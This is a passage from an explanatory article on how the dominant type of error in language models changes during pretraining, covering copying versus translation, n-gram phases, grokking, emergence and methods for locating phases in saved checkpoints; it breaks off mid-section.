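# How the Main Type of Error Changes During Language Model Training

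## What does it mean for one type of error to give way to another?

Early in training, a multilingual language model asked for the German word for "dance" often outputs "dance". After further training, the same model outputs "tanzen". Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026) documented this shift in *Copy First, Translate Later*, using a model they trained on nine languages.

Researchers have found similar shifts in other tasks, where the most common kind of mistake changes while the model is still learning. The kind of mistake a model makes at a given point in training hints at how it arrives at its answers, and so at what it has learned so far, whereas a test score only counts the wrong answers.

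### How a language model learns from text

A language model assigns probabilities to the next token in a text, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. The German word "irrtümlich" ("mistaken"), for instance, may begin with the token "irr". The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. This score, called the logit, can be any real number. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

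The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with a toy vocabulary of four words and the opening "So long and thanks for". Logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Adding the same number to all four logits would leave the probabilities unchanged, so only the gaps between logits matter. Researchers therefore often compare two candidate answers by subtracting one logit from the other. A positive difference means the first candidate is more probable.

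Pretraining is the first stage of building a large language model. The network processes an enormous body of text and predicts each token from the ones before it. The loss measures how bad these predictions are. For a single token, it is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. In the toy example, the loss is about 0.82 if the next word is "all" and about 2.5 if it is "that". Training averages the loss over a batch of text and adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to lower that average. Each adjustment is called a training step.

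This procedure includes no explicit translation task. Körner and colleagues deliberately added no paired texts in two languages, although their data contained small amounts by accident. A model at this stage has also not been trained to follow instructions, so they prompt it to translate by showing it five translated word pairs and a sixth pair to complete.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in training. Each checkpoint is a working model, so researchers can run the same test on every one and track how the answers change during training. Much of this research uses Pythia, a family of openly released models. According to *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026), each Pythia model comes with 154 checkpoints: one from before training, ten at widening intervals up to step 512, and one every 1,000 steps from there up to step 143,000.

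### What happens inside the network

Most language models today are transformers, which are networks made of a stack of layers, usually between about a dozen and a hundred. For each token in the text, the network keeps a long list of numbers that at first represents only that token. Each layer then adds to the values of these numbers. Researchers call this running total the residual stream.

Each layer has attention heads, which move information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and a feedforward block, which processes each position separately. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of their textbook, illustrate the need for attention heads with the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired". The code for "it" means little until the network has brought in information from "chicken". A head computes how relevant each earlier position is,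 takes a weighted sum of the information from those positions, and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. After the last layer, the network converts the residual stream at the final position into logits.

Since every part works by addition, the logits are themselves a sum. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write it as

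logit of a token = contributions of all attention heads + contributions of all feedforward blocks + contribution of the last input token's own code.

One head can therefore raise the logit of a word while another lowers it, and the output depends on their combined effect. Suppose one group of heads adds 2.0 to the logit of "dance", and the rest of the network adds 1.5 to the logit of "tanzen". The more probable answer is "dance". If further training raises the second contribution to 2.5, the answer becomes "tanzen", and the error disappears from the output even though the heads that caused it work exactly as before.

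### Error modes and strategies

An error mode is a recognisable type of wrong output, such as copying a word from the prompt instead of translating it. The dominant error mode is the one that accounts for the largest share of a model's wrong outputs at a given checkpoint. It can therefore change even if no error becomes more frequent. Suppose an early checkpoint gets 80 of 100 words wrong, copying 50 and translating 30 into the wrong German word, and a later one gets 40 wrong, copying 15 and mistranslating 25. Both errors have become rarer, but the dominant error mode has changed from copying to mistranslation.

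A phase is a stretch of training with one characteristic pattern of behaviour, and its boundaries depend on a stated criterion. Körner and colleagues place their boundary at the point where the model first translates words that share no tokens with their translations. They note that a different word list or different training data could move this boundary.

All of this can be observed in the outputs, but a strategy, meaning a way of producing answers that the model has learned, has to be inferred, and outputs alone often support more than one inference. For example, the Spanish word "incorrectamente" is also a valid Portuguese word, so a model that copies it gets the answer right. Such pairs make up 4.4% of the test by Körner and colleagues. Because copying produces both errors and correct answers, a fall in copying errors could mean that the strategy has weakened, or that the model now uses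 it mainly where it works.

Conversely, an error labeled a mistranslation may have begun as a copy. The model of Körner and colleagues translated "irrtümlich" into French as "irréparable" ("irreparable") instead of "erroné". This looks like a mistranslation because "irréparable" is a real French word with the wrong meaning, but Körner and colleagues interpret it as a copy of the first token, "irr", which the model then completed in French.

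Grammar raises the same difficulty. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (Michaelov and Arnett, 2025) tracked how models choose between verb forms such as "is" and "are". The choices first matched the overall frequency of each form and later matched the noun nearest the verb. This pattern could come from n-gram prediction, which relies on the frequencies of short word sequences, or from a more general ability to use increasingly long stretches of context. The paper leaves open which explanation is right.

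To infer a strategy from an error mode, researchers have to intervene in the network. Körner and colleagues first used the model's outputs to propose two mechanisms: copying and a representation of meaning that the languages share. They then doubled or halved selected weights to see whether copying rose or fell. Experiments like this can provide evidence against a proposed strategy, which examining more outputs seldom does.

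### Why a falling loss can hide a growing error

It would be natural to expect a growing error to show up in the training loss. Usually it does not, and the reason is mostly arithmetic. The loss at a given point in training is an average over all *N* tokens in a sample of text:

*L* = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ*ₙ*) / *N*, with *n* = *N*.

A test of one skill covers very few of the tokens that the loss is averaged over. If one token in 10,000 belongs to the kind of sentence tested, and the loss on those tokens rises by 2 points, the average loss rises by 0.0002. Ordinary progress on the other tokens lowers the average by much more than that.

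Dahiya and Blondin observed this in Pythia models. They gave the models sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right continuation is "Mary", and checked which of the two names the model gave a higher probability. Random guessing would be right half the time. In the Pythia model with 160 million parameters (weights), accuracy fell to 0.317 at step 2,000 before recovering. But from step 1,000 to step 10,000, the loss on a fixed sample of ordinary text fell at every checkpoint, from 3.73 to 2.68. This means the typical probability the model gave the correct next token rose from about 2.4% to about 6.9%.

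Averaging is only part of the explanation. The loss on a token depends only on the probability of the correct token, whereas a forced choice compares that probability with the probability of one particular wrong token. At the low point, the repeated name had an average probability of 0.0238 and the correct name 0.0118, so together they had less than 4% of the total. In principle, the correct name can become more probable, which lowers the loss, while the wrong name's probability rises faster and overtakes it.

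Studies that track individual tokens show changes that the average loss hides. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, recorded the loss of individual tokens during the training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. A typical token's loss stays on a plateau, drops within a fairly short interval, and settles on a lower plateau. These drops happen at different times for different tokens, so the summed loss follows a smooth curve. For some tokens the loss rises, and the curves that Wang and colleagues fitted allowed for this.

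*Rho-1* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024) tracked the loss on about 320,000 individual tokens while a model with 1.1 billion parameters underwent continued pretraining on mathematical text. The loss fell markedly on 26% of the tokens, stayed low on 51%, stayed high on 11% and rose on 12%. These shares may not hold for a model that starts from random weights, because this one had already been pretrained and was now being trained on a new kind of text. Still, they show that the overall loss curve can be smooth even when the loss rises on a sizeable minority of tokens.

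The loss curve of a single example can also hide several changes. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) studied a model that learned to add three-digit numbers. When they grouped examples by the shape of their loss curves, the groups corresponded to digit positions. When they then split each curve according to the directions in which the weights were moving, they also found a second skill, carrying a digit.

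Average accuracy has the same weakness as average loss. A model that always rates "is" above "are" scores 100% on singular subjects and 0% on plural ones. On a balanced test, its average is 50%, the same as that of a model that guesses at random, so separate scores for singular and plural subjects are needed to tell the two models apart.

### Four courses that an error can take

One type of error gives way to another when the first type's share of errors falls below the second's. Following each error individually helps explain how this happens, and four patterns recur.

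*An error that fades* is present from the first checkpoints and becomes rarer. For example, Michaelov and Arnett found that models preferred "is" regardless of the subject at the start of training. This preference then weakened, first in simple sentences.

*An error that rises and then fades* is rare at the start because the network cannot yet do what produces it. Copying is an example, because a network with random weights has not learned to find a word in the prompt and reproduce it. The preference for the wrong name also rises and then fades, so accuracy starts near one half, falls well below it, and later climbs to almost 100%.

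*An ability lost and regained* produces a U-shaped curve, in which performance is good, then worse, then good again. Its accuracy graph closely resembles that of the previous pattern but has a different starting point. In the test with two names, the models began at chance, so they had no ability to lose. Even a high starting score can be weak evidence of an ability. After a phrase such as "the athlete near the bikes", the verb should be singular. A model that always favours "is" gets this right from the beginning without having learned agreement, loses accuracy once the plural noun beside the verb begins to affect its prediction, and recovers later.

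*An error that appears late* occurs in a model that used to do better. Michaelov and Bergen (2023), in *Emergent Inabilities?*, ran twelve tests on Pythia models and found that the largest, with 12 billion parameters, got worse on eight of them as training went on. They chose tests on which larger models were already known to do worse, so this result is weak evidence about tests in general. One of the eight, Memo Trap, tests whether a model can give a famous quotation a different ending when instructed to. For example, the model is told to end "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy", and the error is to write "fonder". A model can presumably make that mistake reliably only after it has memorized the saying, which would explain why more training makes it do worse.

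These patterns describe only the part of training that researchers observed. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), which tracked Anthropic models through training, reports a case in which performance fell, recovered, and then rose and fell again in a single run. An error that appears late in one experiment might therefore have faded if training had continued.

### Grokking and emergence

Two better-known ideas about sudden learning are closely related to this subject. One is grokking, or delayed generalisation, in which a network fits its training examples almost perfectly but performs poorly on new examples for a long time before improving. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term using small transformers that learned tables of arithmetic. In the most striking case, a network trained on half of all possible equations for division modulo 97. It answered those equations almost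 perfectly in under 1,000 steps, but it barely improved on the other half until step 100,000 and needed nearly a million steps to reach the same level. Researchers have since induced grokking on other kinds of data, as *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) notes. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) describes the reason for the long delay as still unresolved and offers a theory of it.

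Grokking is defined by a gap between a network's performance on examples it has trained on and its performance on new ones, and the definition does not specify what the wrong answers look like. A change of error mode is a change in the kind of wrong answers a network gives between two checkpoints. It can happen without a performance gap or prior memorisation. Both can happen together, for instance if a network's mistakes on new equations change in kind before they disappear.

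Emergence usually refers to scale. Michaelov and Bergen, following Jason Wei and colleagues, describe it as a point at which language models of a certain size improve rapidly at a task. Some researchers also apply the idea to training time. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports an abrupt change early in training, visible in measures such as the number of correctly formed words. Researchers disagree about whether such jumps are real or come from the way they measure performance. In either sense, emergence describes how quickly correct answers become more common. The dominant type of error, however, can change while accuracy stays the same, as when a model replaces fifty copied words with fifty mistranslations.

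## How are these phases found in saved checkpoints?

To find when the main type of error changes, researchers run the same prompts through a series of checkpoints, put each output into exactly one category, and plot each category's share against training time. They then set a criterion for where one phase ends and the next begins, and repeat the measurement with other prompts and, if they can, other training runs. The choice of checkpoints, prompts, categories, or criterion can change a phase's measured timing, and some of these choices can make one appear or disappear in the results.

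### Sorting the answers

The translation test by Körner and colleagues covers 100 concepts in nine languages, which makes 7,200 items across 72 language directions. At each checkpoint the model answers by greedy decoding, always taking the most probable next token. A program cuts the answer at the closing quotation mark, ignores capitalization and sorts the answer by what it matches. An accepted translation counts as correct. The word the model was supposed to translate counts as source word copying, and a translation taken from one of the five example pairs in the prompt counts as context copying. Anything else counts as some other error.

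These rules overlap, because a copied word can also be a correct translation. The natural way to make the categories exclusive is to check for correct answers first, so that only wrong answers are counted as copied.

The results also depend on the list of accepted translations. Körner and colleagues compiled theirs from translation systems and dictionaries, filtered it with a language model and checked it by hand, but they expect that it still lacks some valid synonyms. If the model answers with one of these, the answer is counted as an error. This probably affects the results more late in training, when the model produces more real translations. The prompt can also affect the results. None of its example pairs contains a word that is the same in both languages, which may make the model less likely to copy.

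### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a researcher gives 1,000 translation prompts to three checkpoints of one model and counts correct answers, wrong copies and all other errors.

| Checkpoint | Correct | Copied | Other errors | Copying as share of outputs | Copying as share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 50 | 300 | 650 | 30% | 32% |
| Middle | 150 | 550 | 300 | 55% | 65% |
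| Late | 350 | 200 | 450 | 20% | 31% |

From the early to the middle checkpoint, accuracy triples from 5% to 15%, and copying rises from 30% to 55% of outputs, while other errors become less common. The model is getting better at the task, though someone who looked only at copying might conclude that it was getting worse.

The last two columns divide the number of copies by different totals, one by outputs and the other by errors. At the early checkpoint, the model made 950 errors, of which 300 (32%) were copies. At the late checkpoint, it made 650 errors, of which 200 (31%) were copies. Copying fell by a third as a share of outputs but hardly changed as a share of errors, because total errors also fell by about a third.

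Körner and colleagues report that copying peaked at 53.2% of errors and reached 56.3% of outputs. These figures must come from different counts, perhaps because one includes copies that happened to be right. If both counted only wrong copies, copying's share of errors would be at least as large as its share of outputs, since a model cannot make more errors than it gives answers.

Which error type is dominant depends on how finely the researcher sorts the errors, because an error type needs a smaller share to be the largest when there are more categories. In the table, the dominant type appears to go from "other" to copying and back to "other", but "other" combines every type of error that the researcher did not name. Suppose the 650 other errors at the early checkpoint consist of 250 answers that repeat a frequent word, 220 unrelated words and 180 fragments. Copying, with 300 cases, is then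 the largest category from the start.

### Which checkpoints exist, and what the gaps hide

Many researchers use checkpoints released by others. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the same English text in the same order. They also published a tool that reconstructs the exact text used in each training step, which covers about 2.1 million tokens. The step number doubles from one early checkpoint to the next, and later checkpoints are about 2.1 billion tokens apart.

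Pythia originally offered one training run per model size. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine more runs for each of five sizes between 14 and 410 million parameters, producing about 7,000 new checkpoints. The runs used different random starting weights and training text shuffled differently.

Researchers can check results from Pythia against OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Dahiya and Blondin tested the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model at step 1,000, when it had processed about 4 billion tokens. A Pythia model at the same step has processed about half as many, so comparisons between families should use token counts rather than steps.

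Groups that train their own models can save checkpoints more often. Körner and colleagues saved 200, one every 185 million tokens, which is about eleven times as often as in the later part of Pythia's training. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) saved 222 checkpoints per run and steadily widened the gap between them from 100 steps at the start to 25,000 at the end. Most of the checkpoints therefore come early in training, when models change fastest.

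Researchers often skip most of the available checkpoints to save computing time. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of how models handle ambiguous words, used all 154 checkpoints for the smallest Pythia model but only 20 for the larger ones. For their accuracy tests, van der Wal and colleagues used the early checkpoints up to step 1,000, then step 3,000, and then one checkpoint every 10,000 steps.

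If the middle checkpoint in the invented example were missing, the results would show accuracy rising from 5% to 35% and copying falling from 30% to 20%, but not that the model had at one point copied more than half of its answers. The schedule that van der Wal and colleagues used would skip step 2,000, where Dahiya and Blondin found the lowest accuracy on their two-name test in two of the three main Pythia models.

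A gap between checkpoints can also hide how low accuracy fell and when. Dahiya and Blondin had access to a separately trained 160-million-parameter model with a checkpoint every 50 steps, and its low point came at step 2,850. The official model of that size has checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, which show only that its low point probably fell between steps 1,000 and 3,000. Its accuracy may have dropped lower than at any saved checkpoint. If two changes happen inside one gap, nobody can tell which came first, which is a serious problem when one is supposed to have caused the other.

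Individual answers also fluctuate. Körner and colleagues' model translated 57.8% of the word pairs correctly at one or more checkpoints, but only 32.1% at the last one. The overall share of correct answers can therefore stay stable while many of the words the model gets right change.

### Free answers and forced choices

Greedy decoding lets the model respond without restricting its answer, so it can reveal errors that nobody expected, but it shows only the most probable token at each step. A forced choice compares the probabilities of two given answers and detects a preference between them even if the model would write neither.

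Forced choices and free answers can give very different pictures of the same checkpoint. At the 160-million-parameter model's low point in the two-name test, it chose the right name on only 31.7% of prompts when forced to pick one. But Dahiya and Blondin found that under greedy decoding, it wrote neither name on 98.67% of prompts. Free answers alone would have put nearly everything under "other" and hidden the preference for the wrong name. Forced-choice results alone might suggest that the model often wrote the wrong name.

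A period of below-chance accuracy can only appear in a forced choice between two answers, where chance is one half. When the model answers freely, it chooses from tens of thousands of tokens, so chance accuracy is close to zero and the model can't score noticeably lower.

When the two answers in a forced choice differ in their number of tokens, researchers must decide how to score them. Michaelov and Arnett compared verb forms such as "admire", which is one token in their models, and "admires", which is two. The probability of a two-token word is the product of two probabilities, so the plain method is to add their logarithms. Some researchers divide this sum by the number of tokens to avoid penalising long words, which can reverse the result. Suppose "admire" has a probability of 0.01, and the two parts of "admires" have probabilities of 0.02 and 0.4. Multiplying gives 0.008 for "admires",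 so "admire" scores higher under the plain method. But the average log-probability per token is −4.6 for "admire" and −2.4 for "admires", so "admires" scores higher when the sum is divided. Michaelov and Arnett used the plain sum for their main results and the average as a check.

### Splitting the results by condition

Separate scores for different kinds of word pairs can reveal a model that always copies the source word, just as separate scores for singular and plural subjects reveal one that always prefers "is". Körner and colleagues grouped word pairs by token overlap. In 4.4% of the pairs the source word is itself a valid translation, in 18.5% the two words share some tokens, and in 77.1% they share none. A model that always copied would score 100% on the first group and 0% on the other two.

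Michaelov and Arnett did the same for grammar and found that scores on single sentence types rose and fell sharply while the average across types changed slowly. They grouped their sentences by distinctions that psycholinguists had made long before for experiments on people. Using existing distinctions is a safeguard, because anyone who tries enough ways of dividing a test will eventually find a group with a striking curve. Scores for smaller groups are also noisier. Each language direction in the translation test has only 100 words, so a measured accuracy of 30% has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points.

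### Where one phase ends and the next begins

After plotting the curves, researchers still have to choose a criterion for where each phase begins and ends. In the invented example, only the middle checkpoint belongs to the copying phase if the criterion is that copying makes up more than half of all errors. The early checkpoint also belongs if the criterion is that copying makes up more than a quarter of all outputs.

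Published criteria differ just as much. Dahiya and Blondin define the floor as the checkpoint with the lowest accuracy, and recovery as the first later checkpoint above 50%. Chang and colleagues measure the "age of acquisition" of a token in a particular context. They fit a smooth curve to the token's surprisal (the loss expressed as −log₂ *p*) and count the token as acquired when the curve first gets halfway from the surprisal of random guessing to the curve's lowest value.

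With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, random guessing gives a surprisal of about 15.6 bits. If a token's lowest surprisal is 3.6 bits, the halfway point is 9.6 bits, or a probability of about 1 in 780. The token therefore counts as acquired while the model would still hardly ever write it. The definition works well for comparing tokens, but it has little to do with when correct answers start to appear.

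Kangaslahti and colleagues look for the point where a curve bends most sharply. For a quantity *f* measured at step *t*, they take the *t* that maximises

[*f*(*t* + Δ) − *f*(*t*)] − [*f*(*t*) − *f*(*t* − Δ)],

which is the change over the next Δ steps minus the change over the previous Δ steps. The result depends on the chosen window Δ, which they set to 100 steps in their arithmetic experiment. The formula also returns a step for every curve. A line that rises steadily with a little noise still has a point where it bends most, so a date from this formula does not by itself show that anything sudden happened.

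van der Wal and colleagues ended up with two sets of phases for the same training runs. From test scores and measures of the models' internal representations, they describe an initial learning phase between roughly steps 1,000 and 10,000 and a "critical" one from there to step 100,000. They also fitted a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that assigns each checkpoint to one of a fixed number of states, to summary statistics of the weights. For the 160-million-parameter models, this put boundaries near steps 2,000, 18,000, 61,000 and 100,000. There are four boundaries because the researchers chose five states. They had a reason for five, since a standard statistical criterion rated it near the best for every model size, but four or six would have given a different history.

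A phase boundary is partly a convention, although the shares and scores behind it are measurements. A claim that holds under several reasonable criteria, such as that copying peaked before most translation began, is much more reliable than a claim about the exact step at which a phase ended.

### Jumps that come from the metric

In the best-known objection to sudden changes in language models, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many abilities seem to appear abruptly in larger models only because of the metric. For example, if a model doing addition gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets a five-digit answer entirely right with probability *p*⁵. As *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the share of perfect answers rises from 3% to 17% to 59%, so steady improvement on each digit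 can look like a sudden improvement on whole answers. According to Quanta Magazine, when the three researchers scored addition by the sequence of correct digits, performance improved gradually and predictably with model size.

Their paper dealt with model size, but the argument applies to training time too. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) had already reported that models learn tasks gradually during training, even tasks that show a breakthrough across model sizes. Greedy decoding also has a threshold, because the output changes only when one logit overtakes another. Suppose that on every prompt the copied word's logit starts about 0.5 above the translation's, and that this lead shrinks by 0.1 at each checkpoint. The model copies on every prompt for several checkpoints and then switches to translation on nearly all of them at about the same time, even though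 the lead shrinks at a constant rate.

Several later studies found jumps that remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested intermediate checkpoints on two collections of multiple-choice exam questions. It measured accuracy, the probability of the correct choice, and the Brier score, which is the squared error of the predicted probabilities. The last two are continuous, yet all three began to improve only after the training loss had fallen below a certain value. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared addition models trained from different random seeds and scored each by its highest loss on any single token. The models still fell into two clusters, so a threshold in the scoring cannot be the whole explanation. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* reports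 that several continuous measures shifted at the same time during training.

The objection is therefore right that a metric can easily produce a jump, but not every jump is produced this way. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that the test Schaeffer and his co-authors used to look for emergence can miss real cases. For example, four models of increasing size that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would not pass it.

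The dispute matters less than it might seem for changes of error mode, because one error can overtake another even when both curves are smooth. The choice of metric still affects how abrupt the change looks and when it appears to happen, so it helps to plot the gap between the two errors' logits alongside the share of each kind of output.

### Jumps that averages hide

Kangaslahti and colleagues raise the opposite concern, that real jumps disappear in an average. Their method for finding such jumps, called POLCA, divides up the loss on each example according to how the weights moved. Between two checkpoints, the weights move a certain distance along each of many directions. To a first approximation, the resulting change in an example's loss is

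sum over directions of (slope of the loss in that direction × distance moved in that direction).

POLCA adds a correction for curvature and then groups examples whose loss fell at similar times along the same direction. It was tested on an addition model, a small transformer with 9 million parameters, measured every 20 steps. When examples were grouped by their ordinary loss curves, the highest share of examples that required carrying in any group was 51%. With POLCA, the highest share was 97%.

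These figures are for the best group that each method found, so they show that the skill can be recovered but are weaker evidence of how cleanly the method sorts everything else. In its current form, POLCA finds hidden improvements but mostly filters out the hidden deteriorations that a growing error would cause, which limits its use for studying errors. Before grouping, Kangaslahti and colleagues discard the directions along which the average loss rose. For each remaining direction, they also discard the tokens whose loss rose along it, which removed almost half of the tokens on average. POLCA also needs very frequent checkpoints, and they have tested it only on small models.

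### Repeating the measurement

A share of 30% measured on 1,000 independent prompts has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. Test prompts are rarely independent, though, because researchers make hundreds of them from a few sentence templates, and this can make the error larger. Dahiya and Blondin calculated some of their uncertainties with and without accounting for shared templates. For one effect in the 1-billion-parameter model, resampling individual items gave a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.21, while resampling the three templates first gave −0.06 to 0.40, which is compatible with no effect.

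They also picked the lowest-scoring checkpoint with one set of names and tested it with another. The worst of many checkpoints tends to have scored low partly by chance on the prompts used to pick it, so reusing those prompts would overstate the drop. The same checkpoint scored lowest with both sets.

A second training run often goes the same way as the first, but testing with new prompts cannot establish whether it will. Chang and colleagues trained five models and found that a token's learning curve in one run was typically closer to the same token's curve in another run than to 99.93% of the other curves. However, two of the ten PolyPythias runs with 410 million parameters had loss spikes and sudden drops in accuracy. A researcher who had only one of those two runs might have reported a late loss of ability as a normal stage of training. Körner and colleagues trained a single model, so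 nobody yet knows how far their phase boundary would move in a second run.

### Testing what drives a phase

All of the steps so far describe what a model does. Researchers use two kinds of intervention to find out what causes it.

In activation patching, researchers run the model on one prompt, store its internal state at a chosen position and layer, and insert that state while the model processes another prompt. Dahiya and Blondin did this with their sentences about Mary and John, taking the replacement state from a sentence with "Alice" in place of the second "John". At the low point of the 160-million-parameter model, the logit of the correct name was on average 0.753 below that of the repeated name without the patch, and 0.200 above it with the patch.

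Inserting random numbers of the same overall size gave nearly the same result, at 0.167 above, so the experiment does not establish that the patch worked by removing the information that "John" had occurred before. It shows that the state at the second "John" was pushing the model towards the wrong name, but not which piece of information in that state was responsible, because a patch of this kind replaces all of it at once. The choice of replacement can matter as well. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, replacing the output of the early feedforward blocks with output from sentences without a repeated name raised accuracy from 29.7% to 60.3%, while replacing it with an average raised it only to 46.7%.

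A weight transplant moves what a part of the network has learned. Researchers copy weights from a late checkpoint into an early one, without any further training, and the early model then computes with them. Dahiya and Blondin did this with a single attention head and measured how much of the difference between the early and the final model it made up:

(transplanted − early) / (final − early) = (0.849 + 0.753) / (3.790 + 0.753) ≈ 35%.

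As a control, they transplanted eight other heads together, which closed none of the gap in this model. But they had excluded the twenty heads that contribute most to the right name, so the control rules out only the possibility that just any late weights would have helped. Körner and colleagues transplanted whole blocks of layers to see how far the remaining layers had developed.

If transplanting weights from a later checkpoint improves an early model, those weights are enough to produce the improvement. They may not be necessary, since changes to other parts of the network might have had the same effect. A failed transplant is harder to interpret, because the transplanted part may depend on input that the early layers do not yet supply.

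Neither method can show why training produced one strategy before another. Dahiya and Blondin point out that this would require changing the training data or intervening during training. Pythia makes such experiments practical because the order of its data is public. Biderman and colleagues restarted from earlier checkpoints and repeated the last 7% and the last 21% of training with most of the pronouns changed to feminine ones. The retrained models showed less gender bias on the test the researchers had chosen.

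## What do language models get wrong at the start of training?

A language model with random weights outputs random tokens. In Chang and colleagues' training runs, an untrained model continued "This is" with a string that included "liqueur", "trophies" and "Jakarta". After 100 training steps, 99.8% of the tokens the models produced were "the", a comma or a full stop. After 1,000 steps, the models strung common phrases together, and 86.5% of their continuations contained "of the first". By step 10,000, they mostly wrote coherent sentences, though 10.8% of continuations still repeated some three-word phrase at least three times.

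These early errors follow an order. The models' predictions first resemble the overall frequencies of words, then those of word pairs, and later those of longer sequences.

### Word frequencies and word pairs

The simplest way to predict the next word is to ignore the context. If a body of text contains *N* words and the word *w* occurs *c*(*w*) times, its unigram probability is

*P*(*w*) = *c*(*w*) / *N*.

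The bigram probability also takes account of the preceding word *v*:

*P*(*w* | *v*) = *c*(*v w*) / *c*(*v*),

where *c*(*v w*) is the number of times *w* comes directly after *v*.

The next word in "The kiwi is a bird from New" should be "Zealand", but a model that relied on word frequencies or word pairs could get it wrong. In an invented text of a million words, "the" occurs 50,000 times and "York" 200 times. Their unigram probabilities are 0.05 and 0.0002, so a model that relied on word frequencies would answer "the". "New" occurs 500 times in the same text, followed by "York" 200 times and by "Zealand" 50 times. The bigram probability after "New" is therefore 0.4 for "York" and 0.1 for "Zealand", so a model that relied on word pairs would answer "York".

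Both answers are wrong, but the second is a different kind of mistake. To predict "Zealand", a model has to use "kiwi", six words earlier. Counting word sequences would help only if they were seven words long, and most sequences of that length never occur even in a very large text. Frequency also causes some early grammatical errors, such as "is" after a plural subject.

### Early evidence

Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, trained two transformers and two LSTMs (an older type of network that processes text one token at a time) and followed their loss on several hundred common English words. The loss on many words first moved towards the value it would have if the model predicted from word frequency alone.

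Early in training, one LSTM got worse at predicting rare words as its predictions shifted towards word frequencies. An untrained model gives every token about the same probability, roughly 1 in 30,000 in this case. "Lollipop" is rarer than that, so the LSTM's loss on "lollipop" rose above the level of random guessing. Its average loss still fell, because most of the words in a text are common.

To compare whole sets of predictions, Chang and Bergen used the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a reference distribution *P* and a model's distribution *Q*, it is

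*D* = sum over all words of *P*(*w*) × log₂ [*P*(*w*) / *Q*(*w*)],

which is zero when the two are identical. In all four models, the divergence from the unigram distribution shrank and then grew again. The divergence from the bigram distribution went on shrinking for longer before it, too, began to grow.

Word frequencies carry some information about which word comes next, so any model that learns to predict text should move closer to them at first. That alone would not explain the later growth, which shows that the models had come so close to the unigram distribution that they then had to move away from it. The bigram stage was less expected in transformers than in LSTMs. A transformer starts with random codes for token positions, so nothing in its design singles out the preceding word.

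Chang and colleagues later extended the comparison to sequences of five words. Their five runs came closest to unigram predictions, which reflect only word frequencies, around step 1,000, and then to 2-, 3-, 4- and 5-gram predictions, in that order. The runs also resembled one another most at almost exactly the point where they came closest to unigram predictions. They diverged slightly as they approached 5-gram predictions and then converged again.

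### The same order in different architectures

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) tested a much wider range of models in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*. They examined 1,418 model instances, counting each checkpoint of each training run separately. Most were Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They also included eight runs of GPT-2, a second family of transformers.

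They also trained 18 models of their own, six each with the Pythia transformer, Mamba and RWKV architectures. Mamba and RWKV carry forward a running summary of the text and update it at each token, instead of using attention heads like those in transformers. The 18 models had 130 to 169 million parameters each. Models with the same random seed processed the same text in the same order.

Michaelov and colleagues took test words from web sentences that appear in neither of the two training datasets. They picked one word from each sentence, always the fifth or later, and kept only words that form a single token in every model, which left 77,999 words for the main analysis. At every checkpoint, they computed the model's log-probability for each word and correlated it with the word's *n*-gram log-probability in that model's own training text, for *n* from 1 to 5.

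The correlations peaked in order of increasing *n* across the models. As a model's predictions moved towards longer sequences, they moved away from shorter ones, most of all in the largest models. From step 80 onwards, the predictions of any two of the 18 specially trained models at the same step correlated at 0.93 or more, even when their architectures differed. This makes it unlikely that attention heads produce this order. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the main cause is the task of predicting the next word. However, their evidence for Mamba and RWKV comes only from small models trained on about 2 billion tokens, and all the test sentences were English.

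The timing of the phases varies more than their order. Larger Pythia models generally went through the phases earlier than smaller ones, but larger GPT-2 models generally went through them later. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) notes that in Pythia, the correlations with bigrams and trigrams both peak at around step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens. The neighbouring checkpoints in the analysis were at steps 512 and 2,000, too far apart to separate two peaks that lie close together. Chang and colleagues used more frequent checkpoints, which provide better evidence for the order.

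Different models' predictions come closest to word frequencies at different points in training, even when training is measured in tokens instead of steps. In the runs of Chang and colleagues, this happened after about 33 million tokens. A Pythia model processes that many tokens in 16 steps, well before its own predictions reach that point.

### What the figure of 98% means

An *n*-gram probability for one length overlaps with those for other lengths, so separate correlations cannot show how much each contributes. Michaelov and colleagues therefore fitted a regression at each checkpoint:

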